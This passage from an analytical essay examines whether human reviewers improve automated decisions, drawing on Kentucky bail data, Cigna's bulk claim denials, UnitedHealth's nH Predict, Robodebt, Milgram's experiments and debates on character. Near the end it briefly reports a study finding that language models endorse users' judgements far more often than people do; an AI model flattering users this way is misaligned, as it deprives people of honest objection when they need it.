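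| Facts visible in 80% of unjust cases, noticed in 70% of those, acted on in 80% of those | 200 | 90 | 98 | 208 |
| Reviewer wrongly overturns only 0.1% of sound decisions | 200 | 20 | 10 | 190 |
| Software makes 2,000 unjust decisions | 2,000 | 200 | 80 | 1,880 |

Making the reviewer far more perceptive is not quite enough to break even, because there are so many sound decisions for her to spoil. Making her more careful about overriding them works better. She also does more good if the software is bad. In general, if *p* is the share of the software's decisions that are unjust, *c* is the share of those that she corrects, and *w* is the share of sound decisions that she wrongly overturns, review reduces the number of injustices only if

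*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *w*.

With the original rates (*c* = 0.10 and *w* = 0.01), more than about 9 per cent of the software's decisions would have to be unjust for overriding to make them more just overall. Michigan's fraud-detection system would far exceed that threshold because most of its accusations were false, but a carefully tested system might not reach it.

These rates also affect each other. An official who acts on every doubt will correct more injustices, but she will probably overturn more sound decisions too. Training that only makes officials more willing to override the machine could therefore make decisions less just overall. Officials need to get better at telling unjust decisions from sound ones, which the best bail judges seem to have managed.

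### Errors of unequal gravity

The calculation so far treats all injustices as equally serious. Suppose instead that each of the 20 corrected decisions would have made someone homeless, while each of the 98 new errors gives a few weeks' support to someone who wasn't entitled to it. The reviewer then does more good than harm if wrongful homelessness is at least five times as bad as a wrongful payment (98 / 20 = 4.9). Most people would probably agree that it is. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, implies a ratio of ten.

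The direction of her mistakes also matters. Wrongly overriding a refusal costs the office money and perhaps delays other claims, but wrongly overriding an approval may make someone homeless, which counts as heavily as the injustices she corrects. A reviewer could therefore be worth having if she can only overturn the software's refusals, but do harm if she can also overturn its approvals.

In other cases, such as child protection, both kinds of mistake are serious. A lenient judge may spare a young man a damaging prison sentence, but if he commits another crime, its victim will have had no say in that decision. Weighing such errors requires the kind of ethical judgement that the calculation was supposed to evaluate. Two fair-minded people could weigh them differently and so disagree about whether the same reviewer improves decisions.

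A total also doesn't show who bears the errors. If most of the 98 people were Black, which is easy to imagine given the Virginia findings, they would have a complaint about discrimination that treating 20 other people better would not resolve. Someone could reasonably object to a system that reduced total injustice by concentrating it on one group.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

The example also assumes that someone knows which 200 decisions are unjust. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain why this is often impossible to know. To prove automation bias under the EU's AI Act, a court would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

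Their main example, taken from Langer and colleagues, concerns hiring. The supplier of a screening system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the supplier's test. Yet the employer may look at the applications and conclude that the process was fair. EU discrimination law may give a third answer, because courts rely more on context and less on fixed percentages. A reviewer who adds a fourth woman corrects an unfair result by the supplier's standard, but perhaps not by the employer's.

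Laux and Ruschemeier argue that in legal cases no standard exists outside the procedure itself. The only way to check a court's judgement is another legal procedure, such as an appeal. If an appeal court restores the machine's recommendation, its ruling establishes what the law now requires of the parties, but the appeal judges could have made a moral mistake too.

Laux and Ruschemeier also notice that the Act warns reviewers about trusting machines too much but not about trusting them too little. They suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to accept some human errors to keep humans in control of decisions. In the invented example, that would mean accepting some of the 98 new injustices. Someone who thinks people are owed a human decision might agree to this, but it harms the people about whom the machine made sound decisions that the reviewer overturns.

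Some overrides are more defensible than others, even without an agreed answer. Anyone would agree that the payroll record in the housing case was out of date. People who disagree about how much leniency youth deserves can still agree that a judge should not refuse probation because a defendant is Black. Researchers can therefore identify some bad overrides without knowing the ideal decision in each case.

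They can also test whether a reviewer is consistent, for instance by giving her the carer's file with a rude letter instead of a polite one, or with a name that suggests a different ethnic background. But this test would not catch a reviewer who is consistently too harsh, and software that always gives the same output for the same facts would pass it.

Independent assessors could also compare the software's decision with the official's without being told which is which. This would be especially useful for language models, because the sentencing and bail studies did not cover them and assessors could judge their written reasons alongside the official's. But the assessors might share the official's prejudices, and they would know only what was in the file. If the official granted the carer's claim because of something she said on the phone, the assessors might see only an unexplained exception.

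## How authority, time and incentives limit reviewers

Even when an official is right to override the software, limited time, limited authority and fear of blame can discourage her from doing it. Suppose the housing official has phoned the carer and believes the rules leave room to grant the claim. The official has to clear 60 claims in a seven-hour day, or one every seven minutes, and the call took twenty. She can accept the software's refusal with one click, but to reject it she must write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. If the carer turns out to have lied, an auditor will find the official's name next to the override, whereas probably nobody would ever discover that she had refused an honest carer.

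This official has formal permission to override the system but little practical power to do so, because overriding takes time and effort and could harm her chances of promotion. Unlike automation bias, these pressures needn't change what she believes. She may be sure that the carer deserves support and still sign the refusal. Her employer can remove these pressures, for example by requiring a written reason for every refusal as well as every override.

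### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky's bail law shows how much reviewers' incentives can matter. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the defendant's risk level. The level was low for 0 to 5 points on a 24-point checklist, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release.

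In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, while the share among high-risk defendants barely changed.

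Albright looked most closely at defendants near the cutoff. Someone with 13 points got the recommendation and someone with 14 did not, although they posed almost the same risk. Under the new law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cutoff than just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, partly because judges heard defendants below the cutoff described as "moderate" risk instead of "high". The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points, which is about 40 per cent of the leniency rate for defendants with 14 points (16 per cent).

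The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been reacting to new information. To allow for this, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The results there implied that judges had already used the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. With this correction, the recommendation increased leniency near the cutoff by 30 to 40 per cent.

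New information therefore explains little of the change. Albright also examined people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, yet leniency towards them also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation lowered the cost of a mistake. In a simplified version of the model, a judge demands money if

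*p* × *m* > *q* × *d*.

The chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested is *p*, and *m* is what the judge would suffer if that happened, such as public criticism. The chance that the defendant will stay in jail if the judge demands money is *q*, and *d* is what the judge would suffer from that outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 0.2, *m* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 3. The judge demands money because *pm* is 2 and *qd* is only 1.5. If a recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature, *m* might fall to 7. That would lower *pm* to 1.4, so she would release the defendant without money bail, although her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

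The study provides stronger evidence against new information as the explanation than it does for judges' fear of blame. Some judges may have thought that legislators were entitled to set bail policy, or may have agreed because it saved them from giving a reason. On any of these accounts, judges made different decisions because the institution around them had changed, not because they had become kinder or better informed.

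In this case the institution made leniency easier by choosing where to set the cutoff, which a risk score does not determine. About 90 per cent of defendants fell below the cutoff, but judges had previously been lenient in only 32 per cent of cases. A cutoff of 4 points would have matched their existing practice. A harsh recommendation can make leniency harder. Albright mentions a prosecutor in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics pointed out that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

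This leniency may not have reached all defendants equally. In slides for an earlier version of the study, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. The effect of the leniency on jail numbers is also doubtful. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This is compatible with Albright's results, because Albright measured the first bail decision and not how long people spent in jail.

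### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna made it much harder for its doctors to disagree with an automated denial than to approve it. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's PxDx system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. The system flagged mismatches, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

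According to internal documents reported by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims without seeing the patients' files in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. The denials took about 100 hours in total. At four minutes a claim, they would have taken 20,000 hours, or roughly 60 doctors working full time for the two months. ProPublica does not give an override rate, but a doctor who never sees the file has no basis for an override.

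Monitoring and financial incentives also encouraged denials. Doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It also estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed against the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test.

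Cigna called ProPublica's account biased and incomplete. Cigna (2023) says that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, and that it speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures. It also points out that it uses the system after treatment, so nobody goes without care. This timing reduces the harm but does not explain what the doctors contributed in 1.2 seconds.

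Time limits can weaken a review even when the doctor opens the file. A ProPublica article reposted by Physicians for a National Health Program describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allotted four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the cases properly in that time. These doctors were checking recommendations from nurses, not software, so the problem can arise without automation.

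In March 2025, a federal judge in California let patients continue part of their lawsuit against Cigna (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna Corporation*, 2025). Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge held that the company could not interpret this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

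The judge had to assume for this ruling that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors worked this way. He ruled that three of the six patients couldn't sue over the use of PxDx because it had not processed their claims. The case is still undecided. In August 2026 the two sides asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California for more time to question a Cigna witness, and proposed that the patients apply in late October to represent a wider class. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

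### Predicted recovery times in elder care

Several lawsuits and investigations concern nH Predict, which forecasts how much care an older patient will need after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans, which are a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers told clinical staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm had predicted. That is less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. If the report is right, staff could not depart from the forecast by more than that without missing their target. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide.

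Families of former patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. A judge has dismissed several of their claims but allowed them to argue that the company broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, 2026). These records could show whether staff had a target and what happened to those who missed it.

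UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court has not ruled on whether it does. At a hearing in September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company amend its defence and gave the families until mid-October to name their expert witnesses.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used internal documents from three insurers. UnitedHealth refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. When it tested one automated model, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, this was because the model found evidence that the first reviewers had missed. That may be true, and the timing alone does not show that automation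 caused the wider increase. The subcommittee's staff say the figures are troubling whether software or people made the decisions.

They also warn that doctors and nurses may feel pressure to approve whatever an algorithm recommends, and they want Medicare's regulator to write rules against this. Such rules would have to cover targets and workloads, because the insurers already say that a person makes every final denial. In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote to ask UnitedHealth what it had done since October 2025 to stop software from unduly influencing its clinicians.

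### Public authorities in Poland, Spain and the United States

Staff in public bodies face similar pressures. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a computerised questionnaire. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third group could get very little. Job centre clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Clerks said they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors, although some thought the computer was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way the government had set it up.

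Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, the software produces a risk level, and that level determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level if they think she is in more danger. In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the software's level in 95 per cent of cases.

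An officer who leaves a low VioGén rating unchanged can be making a grave mistake, because the woman may get too little protection. In 2024 Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in the New York Times that a judicial review had examined the cases of 98 murdered women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. This doesn't prove that officers should have overridden the software in all 55 cases. Most women in the system get one of those two ratings, so many of the deaths would fall among them even if the ratings were fairly accurate.

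US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help decide whom to detain. Albright describes research by David Hausman, who found that the release rate fell by half after ICE removed the tool's recommendations to release people. Officers could still release people, and sometimes did, but they no longer had a recommendation to support them. This resembles the Kentucky case in reverse. However, ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not tell how much of the fall came from losing the recommendations. His figure also includes releases that did not override a recommendation to detain.

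### The Uber judgment

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether humans had been genuinely involved in Uber's dismissal of several drivers. Uber had closed their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply because employees on its risk team had investigated each case, and a lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

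The appeal court, however, found that the employees' involvement seemed to be little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before dismissing them. The judgment goes further than the American rulings so far, because the court weighed the evidence and reached a conclusion about what Uber's reviewers had done. The court also expected Uber to prove that the review was meaningful. The drivers could hardly have proved the opposite, since only Uber knew how its staff worked.

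A company could meet much of this standard by training its reviewers and having them phone the driver, but it would still not have to protect a reviewer whose manager thought she reinstated too many people. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires platforms to employ people with the authority to override automated decisions, and protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to know whether reviewers feel safer.

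### What an override rate can prove

Critics often cite a low override rate, such as Poland's 0.58 per cent, as proof that human review is a sham. It can be, but a reviewer who works carefully with excellent software will also override it rarely. As before, let *p* be the share of the software's decisions that are unjust, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of sound decisions that she wrongly overturns. The override rate is then

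*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*.

Very different offices can have the same rate. In each of these invented examples, the reviewer overrides about 1 per cent of 10,000 decisions:

| Office | *p* | *c* | *w* | Injustices corrected | Injustices left standing | Injustices created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, attentive reviewer | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Bad software, reviewer who rarely intervenes | 20% | 5% | 0% | 100 | 1,900 | 0 |
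| Poor software, reviewer who overrides at random | 10% | 1% | 1% | 10 | 990 | 90 |

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. Albright's figures imply that Kentucky judges still demanded money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Yet the recommendations had raised leniency by about half, an effect that the override rate alone does not show. Frequent overriding does not show good judgement either, since most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made overrides that were no better than random.

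Appeals provide some of the missing evidence. According to the two senators' letter, government inspectors found that when people appealed against UnitedHealth's refusals to admit patients to nursing facilities, the company reversed 99.7 per cent of those refusals. The inspectors used data from June 2024 and did not link the refusals to nH Predict. They concluded that each reversal meant a patient had needed an appeal to get care that Medicare covered. But patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, and some may submit new documents. If 5 per cent of refused patients appealed and all of them won, the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent.

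Appeal figures can also change for reasons unrelated to justice. *Refusal of Recovery* describes a UnitedHealth working group that met in December 2022 to explore ways to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer with such predictions could approve the claims of people likely to appeal and refuse the rest. Fewer appeals would then succeed, and the patients least able to appeal would be worse off.

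An office could find out whether a low rate reflects good software by having independent assessors re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed. The assessors would need more time than the reviewers had, and permission to contact the people affected. If they agreed with nearly all the decisions, the low rate would be reassuring. If they found many mistakes, the office would know its reviewers were missing them, but not why.

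To help find out why reviewers correct few mistakes, the office could give randomly chosen reviewers half as many files for a month. If they corrected many more mistakes, they had been overloaded. If they corrected no more than before, they might be deferring to the software, or the files might not contain the facts they needed. Planting a few recommendations with obvious errors would help to distinguish these two explanations, as long as someone caught them before they affected a real claimant. A reviewer who has enough time and still approves a refusal that contradicts the first page of the file is probably not reading it critically.

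None of these tests would identify a reviewer who sees the mistake but is afraid to correct it. To find such reviewers, the office could let them record in confidence what they would have decided if free to choose, and an outside researcher could compare these answers with the decisions they signed. If the housing official wrote that the carer should get support but signed the refusal, the office would know that she had judged the case for herself and something at work had stopped her from acting on her judgement. The researcher could then see whether private answers and signed decisions differed less often when refusals also needed a written reason, or when managers stopped counting overrides.

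## Whether good individuals or good institutions determine the outcome

An official who believes that the carer should get housing support but signs the refusal anyway may lack courage, or she may work in an office where almost anyone would have signed. An employer who accepts the first explanation will look for better people. One who accepts the second will change the caseload, the approval rules and the way managers respond to overrides. There are three positions to choose between:

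- Design settles the outcome. Under the same rules, workload and incentives, reviewers of very different character get much the same results.
- Design sets the range. It fixes the best and worst results reviewers are likely to get, and their character decides where in that range they fall.
- Character can prevail. Some reviewers get good results even under a design that discourages them, and an employer can find enough of these people to rely on them.

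The last condition matters because, although heroic reviewers exist, a law that puts reviewers into thousands of offices needs more than a few of them.

To tell the positions apart, researchers would have to vary character and design together. They could assess officials' character in advance, assign them at random to a well-designed or a badly designed office, and count the unjust refusals each official corrected. These invented figures show what each position predicts:

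| Position | Bad office, careless official | Bad office, conscientious official | Good office, careless official | Good office, conscientious official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design settles the outcome | 5% | 6% | 60% | 61% |
| Design sets the range | 5% | 15% | 40% | 80% |
| Character can prevail | 5% | 75% | 40% | 80% |

The researchers would need to assess officials' character before looking at their decisions. If they called an official brave because she overrode the software, they could not then use her bravery to explain the override.

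The field studies of judges each cover half of this experiment. Albright found that Kentucky judges became more lenient when the law recommended leniency, so design matters. Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of bail judges beat the algorithm while working under the same rules as the other judges, so individuals matter too. Both results fit the middle position, but neither study shows how the best judges would have done in a worse court.

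### Workload, routine and organised harm

The political scientist Michael Lipsky made the classic case for design in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. Many of them enter the job wanting to help, but find they have too many clients, too little time and conflicting goals. To cope, they develop routines, sort people into crude types, make them wait, and concentrate on the clients most likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these shortcuts in effect become the policy, whatever the legislature intended. Extra money may not help much, because a better service attracts more clients.

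Lipsky found similar habits in very different occupations, which is hard to explain by workers' personalities. But his evidence is observational, and a bad office can also change who works there. If the officials who cannot bear to rush claimants resign, the remaining staff will all behave alike partly because those who behaved differently have left.

Hannah Arendt made a darker argument about officials in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her account of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. She thought he was a careerist rather than a monster, and that he spoke in clichés and seemed unable to think from anyone else's point of view. Historians have since challenged this portrait. Bettina Stangneth used Eichmann's own writings and recorded conversations from his years in Argentina to argue that he was a committed Nazi who pretended in court to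 be a dull functionary.

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman put more weight on organisation. In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), he argued that bureaucracy separates people from the results of their work. Each official completes one small task, sees the victims only as numbers, and judges himself by how well he does the task. An official who approves refusals on a screen works in a similar way, though the harm is far less severe. Bauman's account fits the planners of the Holocaust better than the many killers who shot their victims at close range.

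Arendt and Bauman both believed that people in organisations still have a choice. Arendt told the story of Anton Schmid, a German sergeant who helped Jews escape until the army executed him in 1942. Bauman also stressed that some people put moral duty ahead of their own survival. These examples show that character can determine what a person does, but the deportations continued, so there is little reason to expect it to determine what an organisation does.

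### Milgram's variations

Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962 come closer to testing this, because he changed the situation while keeping the participants similar. A volunteer acted as a teacher, and an experimenter told him to give a "learner" an electric shock for each wrong answer, rising in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. Most versions had 40 participants.

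| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant has to force the learner's hand onto a plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 21% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Another person gives the shocks while the participant does a secondary task | 93% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0% |

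The reviewer's position is uncomfortably close to the one that produced 93 per cent obedience, since she signs a refusal that the automated system has prepared. The most hopeful results come from the versions of the experiment in which a colleague refused to continue or the authorities disagreed.

For ethical reasons, later researchers have repeated only part of Milgram's procedure. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, and found that 70 per cent of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's comparable version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 participants reached the equivalent point. These results suggest that people still obey early orders, but cannot show how many would go to the end.

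The original results also have problems. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to Milgram's recordings and found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people who wanted to stop. Many participants also suspected a trick. Perry and colleagues (2020) analysed Milgram's unpublished records and found that participants who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to defy the experimenter. Some of those who obeyed may therefore have done so because they doubted they were hurting anyone.

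Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that "obedience" is the right word for what participants did in Milgram's experiments. The experimenter's most explicit order, that the participant had no other choice, tended to make people stop. Haslam and Reicher think participants continued because they identified with the scientific project and thought it worthwhile. If so, an official may approve bad refusals out of loyalty to her agency's aims, and telling her she is free to disobey would not help much.

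Individuals still differed under the same pressure. In the first version in the table, 35 per cent of people refused at some point. But when Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) followed up people who had taken part in a French television version, the more conscientious and agreeable ones had given stronger shocks, and an office might well look for those qualities in a reviewer.

### Whether stable virtues exist

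In 1999 the situationist philosopher Gilbert Harman argued from experiments like these that people explain behaviour by character far more than the evidence allows, and that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris, another situationist, defended a more careful version of this view in *Lack of Character* (2002). He denied that many people have "global" virtues, such as compassion in all sorts of situations, but allowed that people have narrow ones. For example, someone might be reliably honest with friends about money and still cheat in exams.

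Doris argued that if compassion were a common and robust trait, trivial changes in circumstances would not greatly affect whether people helped. In experiments, such changes had large effects, so he concluded that compassion of that kind is rare or absent. His evidence included Darley and Batson's hurried seminarians, most of whom walked past a man slumped in a doorway. It also included a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, in which 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a telephone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with one of 25 who had found nothing.

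Some of this evidence is fragile. Other researchers repeated the dime experiment within a few years and failed to find the effect. In the seminary study, half the students were on their way to give a talk on the Good Samaritan. Darley and Batson reported that this made no significant difference to whether they helped, although 53 per cent of those students did, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The experiment had only 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a real effect of having the parable in mind.

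The older research on children's honesty is harder to dismiss. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal. A child's honesty in one kind of test predicted honesty in another only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.23. Weak links between single occasions can still add up, though. If any two occasions correlate at *r*, the averages of two sets of *k* occasions correlate at

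*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With *r* = 0.23 and *k* = 20, the result is 0.86. So an office might learn a good deal from 20 varied decisions about how a reviewer usually behaves. It still could not predict what she would do with the next file, which would be a problem if that decision took courage.

Defenders of virtue have also questioned what the experiments measured. Gopal Sreenivasan (2002) pointed out that a child and a psychologist may not see a situation in the same way. A child who pockets coins left on a table may think whoever finds money can keep it, and still believe stealing is wrong. To test whether someone is consistently honest, researchers need cases that both they and the person being tested would recognise as tests of honesty. In the housing office, an official who refuses the carer may think she is being fair to other claimants, and her refusal would then be poor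 evidence that she lacks compassion.

Rachana Kamtekar (2004) argued that situationists treat a virtue as an isolated tendency to behave in a certain way, whereas Aristotle thought character involved all of a person's desires, beliefs and reasoning. The seminarians had promised to help an experimenter who was waiting for them. Darley and Batson noticed that some of those who hurried past seemed anxious afterwards, and suggested that they had felt torn. Julia Annas similarly holds that a virtue is an intelligent disposition to act for good reasons, which people develop through practice and reflection. She thinks an unreflective habit that any distraction can upset is not a virtue.

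These replies defend the idea of virtue, but they also make virtue harder to rely on. Ancient philosophers expected few people to be fully virtuous, so their view is consistent with most participants failing. A government that appoints thousands of ordinary officials cannot accept most of them failing. And if the seminarians were torn between two duties, the way to get more of them to stop was to give them more time.

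### How daily work narrows an official's concern

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka worked for eight months as a receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he describes his first morning, when he had to turn away people who had taken time off work to apply for help with heating bills. One man, with two screaming children, shouted at him. Zacka wanted first to drop everything and help the man, then to put him in his place. In the end, after barely three hours there, he stared blankly and said he was just doing his job. That afternoon a case manager mentioned that she could see people without appointments if Zacka thought they needed it, so he had more discretion than he had told himself.

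He argues that each impulse can harden into a disposition, which affects what officials notice as well as what they decide. Democratic states need their officials to be efficient, fair, respectful and responsive to individual needs. Nobody can fully meet all these demands with the time and money available, so officials get some relief by concentrating on one. Hard-working, honest officials can become any of three types: the indifferent official, who processes cases and keeps her distance; the enforcer, who looks for cheats; and the caregiver, who devotes herself to the clients who move her.

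In the carer's file, an indifferent official might see an incomplete form, and an enforcer might see someone who had left her job by choice. An official acting as a caregiver would see the sick mother and might grant the claim without considering the next carer. None of them would feel that they had ignored a moral question, because, as Zacka observes, such questions are not marked as such.

This version of the claim that design sets the range adds that the office also changes the official's character over time. In the imaginary experiment, a conscientious official in a bad office might correct 15 per cent of unjust refusals in her first month and 5 per cent after two years. A short study would then overestimate how well good people withstand bad conditions.

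Zacka sympathises with philosophers who emphasise virtue but disagrees with them on two points. He thinks no single trait is always good in an official, who needs to be warm with one person and firm with the next. He also doubts that people can keep a good disposition in every setting without continuing support.

In his view, rules and incentives cannot supply all of that support. Individuals also have to watch their own reactions, colleagues with different outlooks have to challenge each other, and managers have to avoid rewarding one value at the expense of the rest. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018) explains how the case managers reasoned together by comparing a new case with familiar ones and asking which differences mattered. An enforcer and a caregiver who argue about the carer may notice things that either would miss alone.

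Zacka's evidence comes mainly from one agency and from other researchers' fieldwork, and he did not measure how much colleagues improve decisions. He also studied officials who meet their clients, whereas a reviewer who works alone at a screen has fewer occasions to feel sympathy or anger and no colleagues nearby to disagree with her.

Software may isolate reviewers further. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that reviewers learn to exercise judgement through their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected, and that a system whose output sounds certain gives them less reason to ask anyone's advice. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, so a model is a poor substitute for a colleague who might object.

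### Staff who warned against Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tested officials' character on a large scale. Its software, which involved no sophisticated AI, divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly between fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other half. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, the government would demand money back.

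The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that this method was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined files and asked employers for evidence. The scheme was meant to save money by removing most of that work, so its design took away the reviewer's role regardless of how well individual officers would have performed it.

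Staff objected from the start, and Macdonald (2023) lists their warnings in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In November 2014 an acting director in the Department of Social Services wrote that averaging did not accord with the legislation. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the Department of Human Services, told her superiors that staff were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act". A year later the head of her department assured all staff that the way they assessed income had not changed. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor replied, "you are being misled". The Goulburn Post quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that Taylor was "absolutely correct in the points she made".

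Taylor's conduct counts against the idea that an institution determines what everyone in it does. But the scheme continued for almost three years after her email, which supports the view that an institution's design determines outcomes even when it doesn't determine how individuals act. Taylor saw the mistake and said so, but she had no power to stop it, and her managers had no obligation to answer her properly. Other staff kept quiet or spoke only anonymously. Johnson (2023) reports that some who gave evidence to the Royal Commission withheld their names because they feared repercussions.

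Individuals in senior positions could have made more difference. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 current and former officials broke the service's code of conduct 97 times. The taskforce thinks the scheme might have ended sooner if some senior officials had been more courageous once its flaws became clear. It also describes workplaces that discouraged criticism, and senior people who blamed their inaction on being too busy. Many of them cited long careers without breaking a rule as proof that they were ethical, but few seem to have asked whether the scheme was fair.

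*Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) describes an episode that looks almost like an experiment. Over the summer break of 2016–17, a stand-in secretary and a stand-in chief lawyer ran the Department of Human Services. They questioned whether the scheme was legal and suggested getting advice from the government's own solicitors. The usual office-holders took no further action when they returned. Mulgan thinks this shows how far the regular leaders had strayed from their duty, and he considers officials' values more important than institutional structure.

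The episode can also support the opposite conclusion. The stand-ins had not spent two years defending the scheme and would not have to live with the consequences of stopping it. Perhaps they were no braver than the people they replaced and had less to lose. In that case, an organisation could get the same benefit by regularly asking outsiders to review its decisions.

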